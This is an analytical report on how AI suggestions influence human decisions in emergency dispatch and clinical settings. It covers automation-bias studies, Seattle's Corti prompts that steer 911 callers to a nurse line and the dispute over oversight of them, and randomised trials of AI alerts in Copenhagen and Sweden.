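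Blame is likely to be unequal where the software has the backing of management. An operator who overrides it and turns out to be wrong has departed from the system on her own authority. One who agrees and turns out to be wrong can point to the screen. Scientific American describes the position of American nurses who worked with a sepsis-prediction algorithm from the health software company Epic. Later evaluations found it substantially less accurate than advertised, but by then the imperfect product had become policy. (Epic maintains that the model improved outcomes in clinical studies and says a newer version performs better.)

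In dispatch, fear of blame can also encourage an operator to override the AI. Sending a needless ambulance rarely ends a career, but a death after a slow response might. An operator may therefore feel free to override a C but reluctant to override an A. She would then correct the AI's under-triage but confirm its over-triage. However, the evidence that blame drives decisions is weaker than the reasoning. In the pilot experiment, imposing accountability made no significant difference.

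### How often wrong advice displaces a right answer

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a 2025 randomised trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and were free to consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. All had taken 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, it averaged about 28 points per case.

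Neither the training nor the freedom to ignore the advice prevented this. But the trial compared wrong advice with right advice and had no group without AI, so part of the gap is due to right advice helping one group.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) compared visible advice with hidden advice, and of these studies its set-up is the closest to a live call. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. An AI assistant followed each conversation. In randomly chosen consultations, it displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask while the doctor was still talking to the patient. In the others, its advice was hidden. After adjustment, doctors included the right diagnosis among up to three answers in 74.6% of consultations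 with the display and 62.3% without it.

The AI's main suggestion was wrong in 98 consultations. Doctors who could see it put the same wrong diagnosis first in 29 of 51 cases (57%), compared with 19 of 47 (40%) for doctors who couldn't. At the 40% rate, the doctors who saw the suggestion would have made about 21 of their 29 errors without it. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 36.8, so the result is compatible with either no effect or a very large one. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

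In this trial, consultations took 11% longer with the display, about six minutes instead of five and a half. A dispatch operator with 90 seconds has little time to spare. On the easiest quarter of cases, doctors did 7.7 points worse with the AI than without it. That figure comes from an exploratory analysis, but it suggests that AI advice may help least on the calls an operator already handles well.

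Published rates of automation bias vary widely, partly because researchers divide by different totals. The 7% that Rosbach and colleagues report is 38 of all 560 AI-aided estimates, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, there were 17 decisions in which physicians gave up a right answer when the model was wrong. That is 2% of all 736 decisions, but 35% of the 48 in which the physician had been right and the model was wrong. To measure how well its operators resist bad suggestions, a centre needs the percentage based only on cases where the operator was right at first and the AI was wrong. The percentage of all decisions shows how many callers are affected, but it will fall as the AI becomes more accurate, even if operators get no better at resisting.

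The balance between help and harm also depends on what the researchers count. The 38 harmful switches in the pathology experiment concerned whether a sample was above or below 25% tumour cells, a threshold for one kind of DNA test. Correct advice led to 29 helpful switches across the same threshold. By this count, the AI did slightly more harm than good, although it brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth on average. Dispatch has similar thresholds, so an AI could improve an operator's estimates of how ill patients are overall and still lead the operator to wrongly assign some patients a code with a slower response.

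In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, and accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

### Time pressure

Rosbach and colleagues gave their experts a ten-second countdown for half of the images. Wrong AI advice led the experts to abandon a correct first answer in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. These estimates missed the true value by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Nineteen cases per condition are too few to show that time pressure has no effect on how often such errors occur, and the comparison of their size is only descriptive. The experts' reliance on the AI, measured from 0 to 1 across all images, rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant increase.

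Rosbach and colleagues caution that a countdown is artificial for pathologists, who feel pressure from the number of samples waiting. A countdown is fairly realistic for an operator who has to code a call within a minute or so. But the experiment has no caller, who would take up attention as well as time.

Other evidence is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied more on automation when time was short and another in which they relied less. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) found that correct computer alerts sharply reduced errors. When alerts were wrong or missing, people made both omission and commission errors. Interruptions and more complex tasks made no difference to these errors.

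These results may conflict because people in a hurry tend to do whatever takes the least effort, which depends on the task. On an emergency call, it would depend on how the screen presents the suggestion. Accepting a pre-filled code is quickest, while a pop-up may be quicker to dismiss than to follow. The same time pressure could therefore increase reliance in one centre and reduce it in another, though none of these studies tested that directly.

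### Does expertise protect people?

Ziadeh and Knoche argue that much of the evidence for automation bias comes from people with no reason to resist it. They count nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited paid online workers for tasks they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two tested people with relevant training on tasks outside their normal work. Three tested experts on their own kind of task and found much weaker evidence of bias. (These groups total ten, so the count is approximate.) All four studies that found no bias also tested experts on their own kind of task. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that people who don't care about the outcome do the minimum, which can mean accepting the AI's answer.

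This argument favours the operator because she has strong reasons to care. Some recent medical results point the same way. In a randomised trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists corrected a wrong diagnosis in 477 of 5,264 AI-aided readings (9.1%). They lost accuracy in 32 (0.6%), and only 12 of those met the strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. These percentages are shares of all readings, so they partly reflect how seldom the AI was wrong.

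*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in real clinics that tested whether a chatbot's assessments changed what doctors wrote in their notes. A classifier could barely distinguish notes written with the chatbot's help from notes written without it, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. These results are evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence against influence on individual patients' notes, because opposite changes could have cancelled out, as they did in Dane County. Comparing each note with what the chatbot had written about that patient would be a more sensitive test.

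Other experiments did give experts their own kind of work and found large effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes one in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of categories. The suggested category was always right for the first ten, which established the system's credibility, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. The radiologists rated these shares of the mammograms correctly:

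| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The task is closer to priority coding than most, because both the answer and the suggestion are one of a few categories. But the gap between the columns combines the help of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones, so it overstates the harm. The AI was also simulated, and the researchers chose its error rate. Still, people also accept wrong suggestions when the stakes are real. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart tracings that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment.

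Experience seems to help. In the model fitted by Rosbach and colleagues, reliance was 0.18 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, among experts with more than 15 years' experience than among those with fewer than five. In a study of X-ray interpretation, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback reduced accuracy by 4.8 points among all participants and by 9.6 points among students. On balance, knowledge and motivation seem to reduce automation bias without removing it, and figures from online workers probably exaggerate the bias among professionals.

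Where operators belong on this range is less clear. They are experts at questioning callers, but may have much less medical training than the doctors in these experiments. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree more often with wrong AI output, and that people defer more when output is hard to check. A radiologist who doubts a suggestion can look at the mammogram again, but an operator can only ask the son another question, and he may not know the answer.

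### Distrust and alert fatigue

People also reject good suggestions. In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, the physician was wrong and the model right in 171 decisions. Physicians still failed to adopt the right answer in 61 of them (36%). *AI Consilium* cites a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 performed strongly on its own. This could happen if doctors overlooked or dismissed its better answers. Rosbach and colleagues point out that the confidence that protects experienced people from bad advice may also lead them to ignore good advice.

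Frequent false alarms are another reason for rejecting suggestions. In the cardiac arrest example, the software is right about 98% of calls, yet 248 of its 338 alerts are false, nearly three for every true one. After a few months, an operator may dismiss all alerts without much thought, including the true ones. This alert fatigue can cancel the benefit of accurate software. *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework*, a review of AI at the bedside, reports that technically accurate tools failed to help when they disrupted nurses' work or added to alert fatigue.

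Alert fatigue and complacency can affect the same operator on the same shift. She dismisses alerts because most are wrong, and she relaxes when there is no alert because the AI is almost always right not to alert. Her log would show many overrides, even though the absence of an alert still influenced how closely she listened on the other 97% of calls. A centre that measured the AI's influence only on calls with an alert would miss this effect.

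She may not be able to correct for any of this by reflecting on it. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* reports on 185 medical students who ranked diagnoses before and after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 of them and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy stayed the same did, so they seem to have noticed that it changed their minds, but they did not reliably notice whether the change was for the better.

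## Did the dispatcher's final say cancel the AI prompts in Seattle?

Since December 2023, AI software from the Danish company Corti has suggested during live calls that Seattle Fire Department operators transfer some callers to a nurse instead of sending an ambulance straight away. The operators have kept full authority over every call. Transfers rose by 32% after the prompts began, so the operators' final say probably did not cancel the AI's influence. However, the published figures can't show how much of the rise the prompts caused or whether callers were better off.

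### From finished calls to live prompts

Corti first analysed Seattle calls before the pandemic to test whether its software could detect cardiac arrest, according to *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026), the Seattle Times investigation that brought the prompts to public attention. In 2019, the department and Corti signed a data-sharing agreement that gave the company 911 calls to train its software.

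That same year, a city technology officer warned the department that using AI on medical calls would pose equity risks. She knew of research showing that AI could repeat or worsen racial and gender bias, and she worried about its effect on life-or-death decisions, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls*. In her memo, she also brought up accents and disabilities, FireRescue1 reports. She recommended several precautions, including a plan to share details with the public, but the department apparently did almost nothing about them.

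At first the department used the AI only to audit finished calls, Assistant Chief Chris Lombard told Beekman. The software checked whether operators had asked the right questions. Corti says in *Seattle's Emergency Services* that staff could reliably review only 0.25% of calls by hand, with each review taking 30 to 40 minutes. An audit can't affect the call it examines, though feedback from it may affect how an operator handles later calls.

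Accounts differ on when AI was first used on live calls. Corti's chief executive has written of real-time support in Seattle since 2019, and the company describes keyword detection that helped call-takers recognise COVID cases. Lombard says live use began later and only in connection with the nurse line. Corti doesn't mention earlier prompts to transfer callers, so its statements are compatible with Lombard's date for those prompts.

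The nurse line opened in February 2022. American Medical Response (AMR), the city's private ambulance contractor, runs it from a call centre in Texas. A nurse there can give advice, arrange a virtual appointment, send the caller to a clinic by Uber or order an ambulance. In the Seattle Fire Department's launch notice (2022), Fire Chief Harold Scoggins said operators could transfer about 8,000 to 10,000 calls a year. The department added the live prompts in December 2023 to help operators identify suitable calls more consistently.

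### What the operator sees and may do

The software analyses every emergency medical call and displays a message on the operator's screen when it classifies one as suitable for the nurse line. Scoggins told a city council committee in September 2026 that the message depends on the caller's words, pace and tone, as Beekman reported in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*. The operator, whom the department calls a dispatcher, can then transfer the call or not, so the prompt is a dismissible pop-up rather than a pre-filled code. Lombard says the department does not penalise operators who ignore a prompt.

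Corti's head of public safety sales gave a conference talk on this kind of product. The IWCE listing, *AI-Assisted 911 Call Diversion*, describes models trained on a centre's own procedures and past calls. If Seattle's software works this way, its prompts partly reflect how other operators handled similar callers, including their mistakes.

Officials have described only prompts to transfer a caller, not prompts to send an ambulance. An operator who follows a wrong prompt will therefore under-triage the call. The software could also contribute to over-triage when it shows no prompt. For example, an operator who would otherwise have transferred a man with a sore knee might send an ambulance because no prompt appeared.

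Without a penalty, operators have one less reason to go along with the AI. Emily Brice of Northwest Health Law Advocates, a nonprofit, told Beekman that incentives to agree with the AI could weaken the human check. In Seattle, fear of blame may even make operators less likely to follow the prompts, since they propose the slower response. If the prompts did raise transfers, it was more likely because they reminded operators, during a hurried call, that the nurse line was an option.

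### What the rise in referrals shows

In a news release from Corti (2024), the Fire Department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the company's technology and "real-time prompting" with raising referrals to nurses by over 50%. A department spokesperson corrected the figure to 32% in May 2026.

If the prompts caused the whole rise in transfers, even the lower figure of 32% means that about one in four transfers (32 of every 132) would not have happened without them, although an operator approved each one. Firehouse's *Seattle 9-1-1 Callers Sometimes Get Uber, Not Ambulance* (2026) reports about 7,400 transfers in 2024. If the 32% compares that year with the one before, transfers rose from about 5,600, an increase of about 1,800 a year, or five a day.

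The department says that its operators decide every call, and its medical director says that the prompts increased referrals. Both can be true, because operators can have full authority over a decision and still be influenced by a prompt. If the prompts did increase referrals, the operators' final say did not cancel that influence.

Sayre's explanation still rests on a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed besides the prompts. The nurse line was less than two years old when the prompts began, so operators may still have been getting used to it. Scoggins has described a rapidly rising call load. If the number of medical calls had risen by 10% over the same period, the share of calls transferred would have risen by only 20%. The launch of the prompts could also have increased transfers by itself, because operators could see that management wanted them to use the nurse line more.

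The 32% could also understate the AI's influence if opposite changes partly cancelled out, as they did in Dane County. Operators may have added some transfers because of a prompt and dropped others because no prompt appeared.

The department could make a better comparison if it has kept recordings from before December 2023. It could run the current software on them, leaving out any calls used to train it, to find those that would have triggered a prompt, and then check whether operators transfer such calls more often now. If their transfer rate rose much more than the rate for other calls, a growing call load would be a poor explanation for the increase.

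A Corti spokesperson told Beekman that the increase aligned with the department's protocols. This may well be right, since the estimated 5,600 transfers before the prompts were far below the 8,000 to 10,000 Scoggins had mentioned at the launch. Operators may have been sending ambulances to many callers whom the protocol would have assigned to a nurse. If so, the prompts had a large and mostly good influence, because each correct transfer may leave an ambulance free for someone sicker.

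But Scoggins's figure was a planning estimate, not a count of callers who could safely wait. A transfer can follow the protocol and still be wrong for the patient. Clinicians could check for this by reviewing a sample of transferred calls without knowing which ones had triggered a prompt. Lombard said the department had no metrics to share on whether the AI was improving outcomes.

### Why operators still differed

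Before the prompts, some operators used the nurse line much more than others. Sayre had hoped the AI would even this out, but he said at a 2025 symposium that it had not.

Total transfers can rise without operators' transfer rates becoming more alike. Suppose one operator transfers 4% of her medical calls and another transfers 8%. If the prompts raise both rates by 32%, the rates become 5.3% and 10.6%, and the gap grows from 4 percentage points to 5.3.

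The lasting differences in transfer rates are some evidence that operators did not simply accept every prompt. If they had, and if each operator received a similar mix of calls, their rates should have moved closer together, differing only because of transfers made without a prompt. So operators seem to have used their freedom to refuse, even though the prompts probably influenced them. Some operators may have ignored nearly every prompt and others followed nearly all of them, which the average would not show.

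The response a caller got therefore still depended partly on which dispatcher answered. Two people with the same back pain could call minutes apart, and one might get an ambulance while the other spoke to a nurse in Texas.

Sayre nevertheless said the department had "validated that this AI system can work" and that the next step was to use it for more serious calls. The rise in transfers suggests that operators respond to the prompts, which they must do for the system to be useful. But it doesn't show that they transferred the right callers, and mistakes would be more dangerous on the calls Sayre wants to add.

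### Why wrong transfers are hard to find

After the operator transfers a caller, a nurse also questions them and can order an ambulance. Beekman reports in *Seattle 911 nurse line faces scrutiny over ambulance delays, lack of oversight* that most callers who reach the nurse line still go to hospital by ambulance. A wrong transfer will therefore often delay care rather than prevent it entirely. The ambulance rides don't show that most transfers are mistakes, because a patient may need a ride without needing it quickly.

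The city does not measure that delay. AMR generally faced penalties if its ambulances arrived late, but in 2022 the department changed the contract to exempt ambulances ordered by nurses from the time standards and tracking. Scoggins told the council committee that these callers "are now out of our system". KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026) also reports that he acknowledged a gap in oversight.

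The operator who takes the call about the father with chest pain might follow a wrong prompt and transfer the call to a nurse. If the nurse then ordered an ambulance and it took two hours to arrive, the city would have a record of the transfer but not of the late ambulance, so nobody reviewing the city's response times would find the error.

According to AMR's figures in Firehouse, 14% of the calls transferred in 2024, or about 1,000, ended with a ride-share trip to an emergency room. In February 2026, the University of Washington Department of Emergency Medicine's *Data system gives EMS leaders real-time insight into 911 response* described a new system that connects patient care records with Seattle's dispatch data. The system could help check operators' decisions, but patients who took a ride-share would have no paramedic's record to connect.

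Some other cities set time standards for ambulances that nurses order, and some have designed automatic upgrades for delayed responses. With those rules, a city could at least count the transfers that led to long waits.

Errors that affect some groups more than others would be harder still to detect. Emily Bender, a computational linguist in Seattle, has long considered automatic transcription in emergency services a nightmare scenario. She argues in the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 that speech processing does not work equally well for everyone, so a centre has to test it on the full range of accents, ages and disabilities among its callers. Scoggins's remark about pace and tone adds to this concern. A caller whose speech is slow because of an old stroke might trigger a prompt when another caller with the same symptoms would not. The operator can hear the caller and may correct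 the error, but she could not tell from the message alone that his speech had caused it.

### The death of Pamela Hogan

Pamela Hogan, a 71-year-old retiree, called 911 in 2022, and an operator transferred her to the nurse line. She waited more than ten hours for an ambulance, despite calling back several times, and was later found dead in her apartment. Her estate sued the city and AMR. Both denied the allegations, partly because it was unclear when she died and whether the wait caused her death. AMR settled in the summer of 2026.

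Her call came at least 11 months before the live prompts began, so it is not evidence that they caused harm. An entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls*, still describes the AI as contributing to delayed responses and at least one wrongful death lawsuit. The department's dates rule out that link to Hogan's suit. The entry's text is marked as AI-generated, and the OECD says it does not represent its official views.

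A caller whom an operator transfers by mistake today, with or without a prompt, could still face a wait like hers, because the contract terms that allowed it remain in place. The city does not know how unusual her wait was because it does not collect the data.

### The dispute over oversight

The Seattle Times published its investigation in June 2026, about two and a half years after the prompts began. The department had confirmed in late May that it had neither told callers about the AI nor put it through a public review. Corti had advertised the prompts in its 2024 release, but few callers were likely to have read it.

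A Seattle ordinance requires a review of certain surveillance technologies. *Surveillance Technology Usage Review* (Garcia and Jones, 2022), a report from the city auditor's office, had already examined the department's ordinary dispatch software, which recommends what type of unit to send. The city had not assessed the Corti prompts under the ordinance, although they also make recommendations to operators, and they rely on the caller's voice.

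The department calls its approach conservative and stresses that the operator has "ultimate authority". Corti likewise says its software supports clinical judgement and does not replace or override it. Bill Schrier, a former head of the city's information technology department, expects AI triage to spread because he thinks it will improve the service.

The outside experts who criticised the department mostly objected to the lack of information. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, said that a person wrongly routed away from 911 has a right to know how it happened. Jevan Hutson, a privacy lawyer who directs a clinic there, does not oppose all use of AI on 911 calls but thinks the governance is inadequate given the stakes. Franziska Roesner, a computer scientist at the same university, said it was not clear whether the AI was good or bad for callers. The department's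 answer, that a human decides, doesn't address these objections, because a caller who knows that an operator approved his transfer could still not know whether a prompt led to it.

At the September hearing, Councilmember Rob Saka welcomed the operators' control and said that humans must remain in the loop "end to end in the journey". The nurse line adds another human, but the city stops tracking a call once it reaches that line. Councilmember Bob Kettle, who chairs the public safety committee, wants the city to track waits for ambulances that nurses order and to consider time standards for them. Scoggins replied that AMR would have to agree because it had signed a new five-year contract in 2025, and that the department had not yet asked it.

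Tracking would reveal long waits, but not whether the AI had contributed to them. To learn that, the city would also need to match each wait with a record of whether the operator had seen a prompt.

When the technology officer's 2019 warning became public in November 2026, experts called for the department to suspend the AI until a public evaluation was complete. During a suspension, operators might again send ambulances to callers who don't need them. But a suspension would also provide new evidence. If transfers fell soon after the prompts stopped, a gradual change such as growing familiarity with the nurse line would be a less convincing explanation for the original rise.

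The Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) covers a different Corti product, Corti Assistant, an app that transcribes conversations between ambulance crews and patients. A pilot is due to begin in August 2026 and run for at least six months. Crews will use the app only after reaching the patient, so the assessment provides no evidence about the prompts.

Officials told the council committee in September that the University of Washington was evaluating how well the prompts work. They gave no details, and no results had appeared by early December. Sayre is both a professor at the university and the Fire Department's medical director, so it will matter who carried out the evaluation and how independent they were of the programme.

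## What have trials of AI alerts in dispatch centres found?

Two randomised trials have tested AI suggestions in live dispatch work by showing them to operators in some cases and hiding them in others. In Copenhagen, alerts for suspected cardiac arrest made no detectable difference to how many arrests operators recognised. In central Sweden, risk scores changed about a quarter of the decisions about which waiting patient got the next ambulance. People made the final decision in both trials, so leaving the decision to a person does not by itself determine how much a suggestion influences it.

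### Copenhagen's recorded calls

After a cardiac arrest, the chance of survival falls by about 10% for every minute without resuscitation, according to Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues (2021), in *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*. An operator who recognises the arrest can talk the caller through chest compressions while the ambulance is coming. But many patients gasp for a while after their heart stops. Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues (2024), in *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, found that callers and operators often mistake the gasping for normal breathing.

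Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, tested a model from Corti, the company behind Seattle's prompts, on recordings of 108,607 emergency calls from 2014. Of these, 918 concerned a cardiac arrest. The model recognised 84.1% of the arrests and the operators 72.5%. It found 117 arrests that the operators had missed, and missed 10 that they had recognised. Its median time to recognition was 44 seconds, compared with 54 for the operators.

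The model also raised more false alarms than the operators. When it suspected a cardiac arrest, it was right 20.9% of the time, compared with 33.0% for the operators. These rates imply about 2,900 false alarms from the model and 1,350 from the operators.

The comparison may also have overstated the model's performance, because the model classified each call at the end of the recording. By then it had processed the operator's words as well as the caller's, including any instructions for chest compressions. Zicari and colleagues note that an operator who suspects an arrest can make the conversation resemble an arrest call to the software. This may partly explain why the model missed so few of the arrests that operators had recognised.

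### The randomised trial

In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2021), Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues ran the same model on live calls from September 2018 to December 2019. The model recalculated the probability of cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a threshold, a random number program determined whether an alert appeared on the operator's screen. The operator could act on the alert or ignore it.

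Because of server failures, the model processed only 169,049 of the 226,130 calls in this period. It flagged 5,847 of them, and the researchers randomised the 5,242 that were eligible. Most of these were false alarms. After excluding the false alarms, repeat calls and calls where someone had already begun resuscitation, the researchers analysed 654 confirmed arrests.

| | Alert shown (318 arrests) | Alert hidden (336 arrests) |
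|---|---|---|
| Operator recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Mean time until the model's alert | 1.39 minutes | 1.33 minutes |
| Mean time until the operator recognised the arrest | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Operator began resuscitation instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Mean time until those instructions | 2.52 minutes | 2.48 minutes |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Blomberg and colleagues report a P value of 0.15 for recognition, the main outcome. The difference in recognition, calculated from the counts, was 2.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 6.8).

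### Why the alerts made so little difference

The trial left little room for alerts to improve recognition, because it could include only arrests that the model had flagged, and these were also easier for people to recognise. Operators recognised 90.5% of arrests in the group without alerts, compared with 77.5% of all 1,110 arrests in the processed calls. According to Zicari and colleagues, the model and the operators missed the same patients, though the model missed fewer.

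Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues (2023) later examined the cardiac arrests that the model had missed in *When the machine is wrong*. In 31% of them the caller had described a completely different condition, in 28% the caller had said the patient was breathing normally, and in 23% there was a language barrier. All of these also mislead people, so the operators got no alert on many of the calls where they most needed one.

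The trial was also too small to reliably detect a modest improvement. Its planners designed it to detect an increase of ten percentage points, but recognition started at 90.5%, so even perfect recognition would have added only 9.5 points. By a standard calculation, a trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of about 5.5 points, which would have required the alerts to prevent more than half of all missed arrests. If they had prevented a third, the trial would probably not have shown it.

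Late alerts are a less convincing explanation. On average, an alert appeared 20 seconds before the operator recognised the arrest. In the other group, where alerts were hidden, the gap was 22 seconds, so seeing the alert saved very little time. This may be partly because the protocol required operators who saw an alert to ask again whether the patient was conscious and breathing. But timing varied widely between calls, and some alerts may well have appeared after the operator had decided.

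In the group that could see the alerts, 2,122 of 2,581 (82%) were false alarms. Copenhagen had about 65 operators, so each saw roughly 40 alerts in 16 months, or two or three a month. Alerts this infrequent seem less likely to cause alert fatigue, even when most are false.

However, the alerts rarely gave operators new information. Judging by the other group, operators would have missed about 30 of the 318 arrests without them. There were therefore about 70 false alerts for each one that pointed to an arrest the operator would have missed. At that rate, an operator would see such an alert about once every three years, so she had little chance to learn that the software could correct her.

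Operators recognised 296 of the 318 cardiac arrests for which an alert appeared. Blomberg and colleagues concluded that operators did not comply with the alerts, but among true arrests this can apply to at most 22 calls. Zicari and colleagues list possible reasons for non-compliance, including low trust, inattention, alert fatigue and an alert design that did not convey enough urgency, but they tested none of them. The operators were already familiar with the alert, having helped to design it, attended an hour's training and used the software for a pilot month before the trial.

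Experience with the alerts could also have helped operators recognise more cardiac arrests in calls without them, which would have hidden part of the alerts' effect. The trial's registration entry, *Machine Learning Assisted Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Emergency Calls* (Emergency Medical Services, Capital Region, Denmark), lists among the matters to investigate whether any increase in recognition came from the alerts or from operators' greater focus on cardiac arrest. In the 2014 recordings, operators had recognised 655 of the 772 arrests that the model flagged, or 85%. The 90.5% recognised in the trial's group without alerts is consistent with such an effect on operators, though other things may also have improved in those four years.

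Of these explanations, the high starting point and the small sample have the best support, because they follow from the trial's own numbers.

### Decisions that the average could hide

The alerts may have changed some decisions despite the null result. Operators who saw alerts missed 22 arrests instead of the expected 30, so the best estimate is about eight extra recognitions, though the data are compatible with anything from five fewer to 22 more. Even if the true average effect were zero, alerts could have helped some operators recognise an arrest and distracted others.

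The main analysis also left out the false alarms, which made up most of the decisions that the alerts could have influenced. These were randomised too, with 2,122 shown to operators and 2,161 hidden. If the alerts made operators send a full cardiac arrest response to patients who did not need one, the two groups would differ in how often this happened. Blomberg and colleagues report only the combined result, in which operators sent less than the full response in 1,519 of the 4,283 cases. Comparing the groups would directly measure whether the alerts caused over-triage, with a margin of error of about three percentage points, much smaller than the one for true arrests.

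The trial also could not measure how operators responded when no alert appeared, because it randomised only flagged calls. Omission errors were perhaps less likely than in normal use, because operators had good reason not to be reassured by the absence of an alert. The server was often down and the trial hid half of the alerts, so only about a third of arrests produced a visible one.

### After the trial

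Copenhagen put the system into regular use in autumn 2020, a few months before the trial's results appeared. Zicari and colleagues, including two of the trial's researchers, assessed it the following year. They report that an operator who ignores a true alert has to justify doing so. This could make operators more likely to follow alerts than they were during the trial.

They also asked whether operators should be free to ignore alerts, since the model recognised more arrests than operators did. If operators in the trial had acted on every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more full emergency responses, or about 28 for each additional arrest. Blomberg and colleagues estimated that this would have increased the number of ambulances dispatched by 2.7%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many ambulances are free.

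These figures describe software from 2018, when the developers had to build their own Danish speech recognition because no suitable model was available. A current system might raise far fewer false alarms.

### Ranking waiting patients in Sweden

In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) studied a different decision, the choice of which patient gets an ambulance when one becomes free and several patients with non-urgent codes are waiting. In the Swedish regions of Uppsala and Västmanland, nurses answer the calls and set the priority, and a dispatcher assigns the ambulances.

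In the trial, which ran from February 2021 to December 2024, a dispatcher who faced such a choice could select the waiting patients on her screen and press a button. The software gave each patient a risk score from the nurses' notes and the answers they had recorded. It then randomly either marked the patient with the highest score or kept the scores hidden. Either way, the dispatcher talked to the nurses before choosing.

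When the scores were hidden, dispatchers sent the ambulance to the model's top-ranked patient in 54.0% of 585 situations (95% CI 50.0 to 58.1). When they could see the marking, they did so in 80.9% of 660 (95% CI 77.7 to 83.9). Assuming the marking never led a dispatcher to reject the model's top-ranked patient, it changed about 27 decisions in every 100. Without the marking, dispatchers would have disagreed with the model in 46 of those 100, so they switched to its choice in about 58% of disagreements.

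The benefit was much smaller. Spangler and colleagues judged each choice by the National Early Warning Score, which rates how ill a patient is from vital signs such as pulse and temperature. They used the ambulance crew's first readings. The ambulance went to the patient with the highest score, or one tied for it, in 68.3% of situations with the marking and 62.5% without it. Random choice would have done so in 55.7%. The odds ratio was 1.28 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63, P = 0.047).

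Although 27 in every 100 decisions changed, only about six more were correct. Some changes made no difference because the patients were equally ill, and some corrections were offset by new errors. On these figures, as many as ten of the 27 changes could have sent the ambulance away from the sicker patient.

The evidence of benefit is also fragile. Spangler and colleagues stopped at 1,245 situations instead of the planned 1,500 because the study had to go into a doctoral thesis. They filled in missing vital signs with a partly random procedure, and report that rerunning it with a different random seed can make the main result statistically insignificant. The groups were uneven, possibly because some dispatchers tried again when the software hid the scores. None of this casts much doubt on the scores' influence on dispatchers, which was several times larger than its margin of error.

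Dispatchers also decided faster with the marking. The median time from pressing the button to sending the ambulance was 96 seconds with the marking and 202 seconds without it. The researchers had not planned this analysis, but it suggests that the marking may have shortened the discussion with the nurses as well as changed its outcome.

The colour of the marking showed whether the model's confidence was high or low. Dispatchers followed the model's suggestion about equally often, 81.7% of the time when confidence was high and 80.3% when it was low. But the suggested patient was the sickest in 78.5% of the high-confidence situations and 67.4% of the low-confidence ones. The dispatchers evidently noticed which patient was suggested but made little use of the confidence level.

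Spangler and colleagues found no clear change in compliance over time. They estimated that the odds of compliance fell 2% each month (P = 0.07). If real, that fall would more than halve the odds over the nearly four years of the trial, so the tool's influence may have weakened as dispatchers got used to it.

The results apply to cases where a dispatcher chose to consult the software. Dispatchers were also meant to leave out cases that should be decided by something else, such as the patients' locations. The software's influence across all their decisions would therefore be smaller than these results show.

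### Stroke tools, language models and other tests

Researchers have tested most other dispatch tools without live operators. *A retrospective study on machine learning-assisted stroke recognition for medical helpline calls* (Wenstrup, Havtorn and colleagues, 2023) compared a model with Copenhagen's call handlers on calls from 2021. The model recognised 63% of strokes and the call handlers 52.7%, according to NeuroNews' *AI tool outperforms human emergency call handlers in identifying stroke*. Of the calls the model flagged as strokes, 24.9% were strokes, compared with 17.1% of those the call handlers flagged. The cardiac arrest model had also found more cases, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct.

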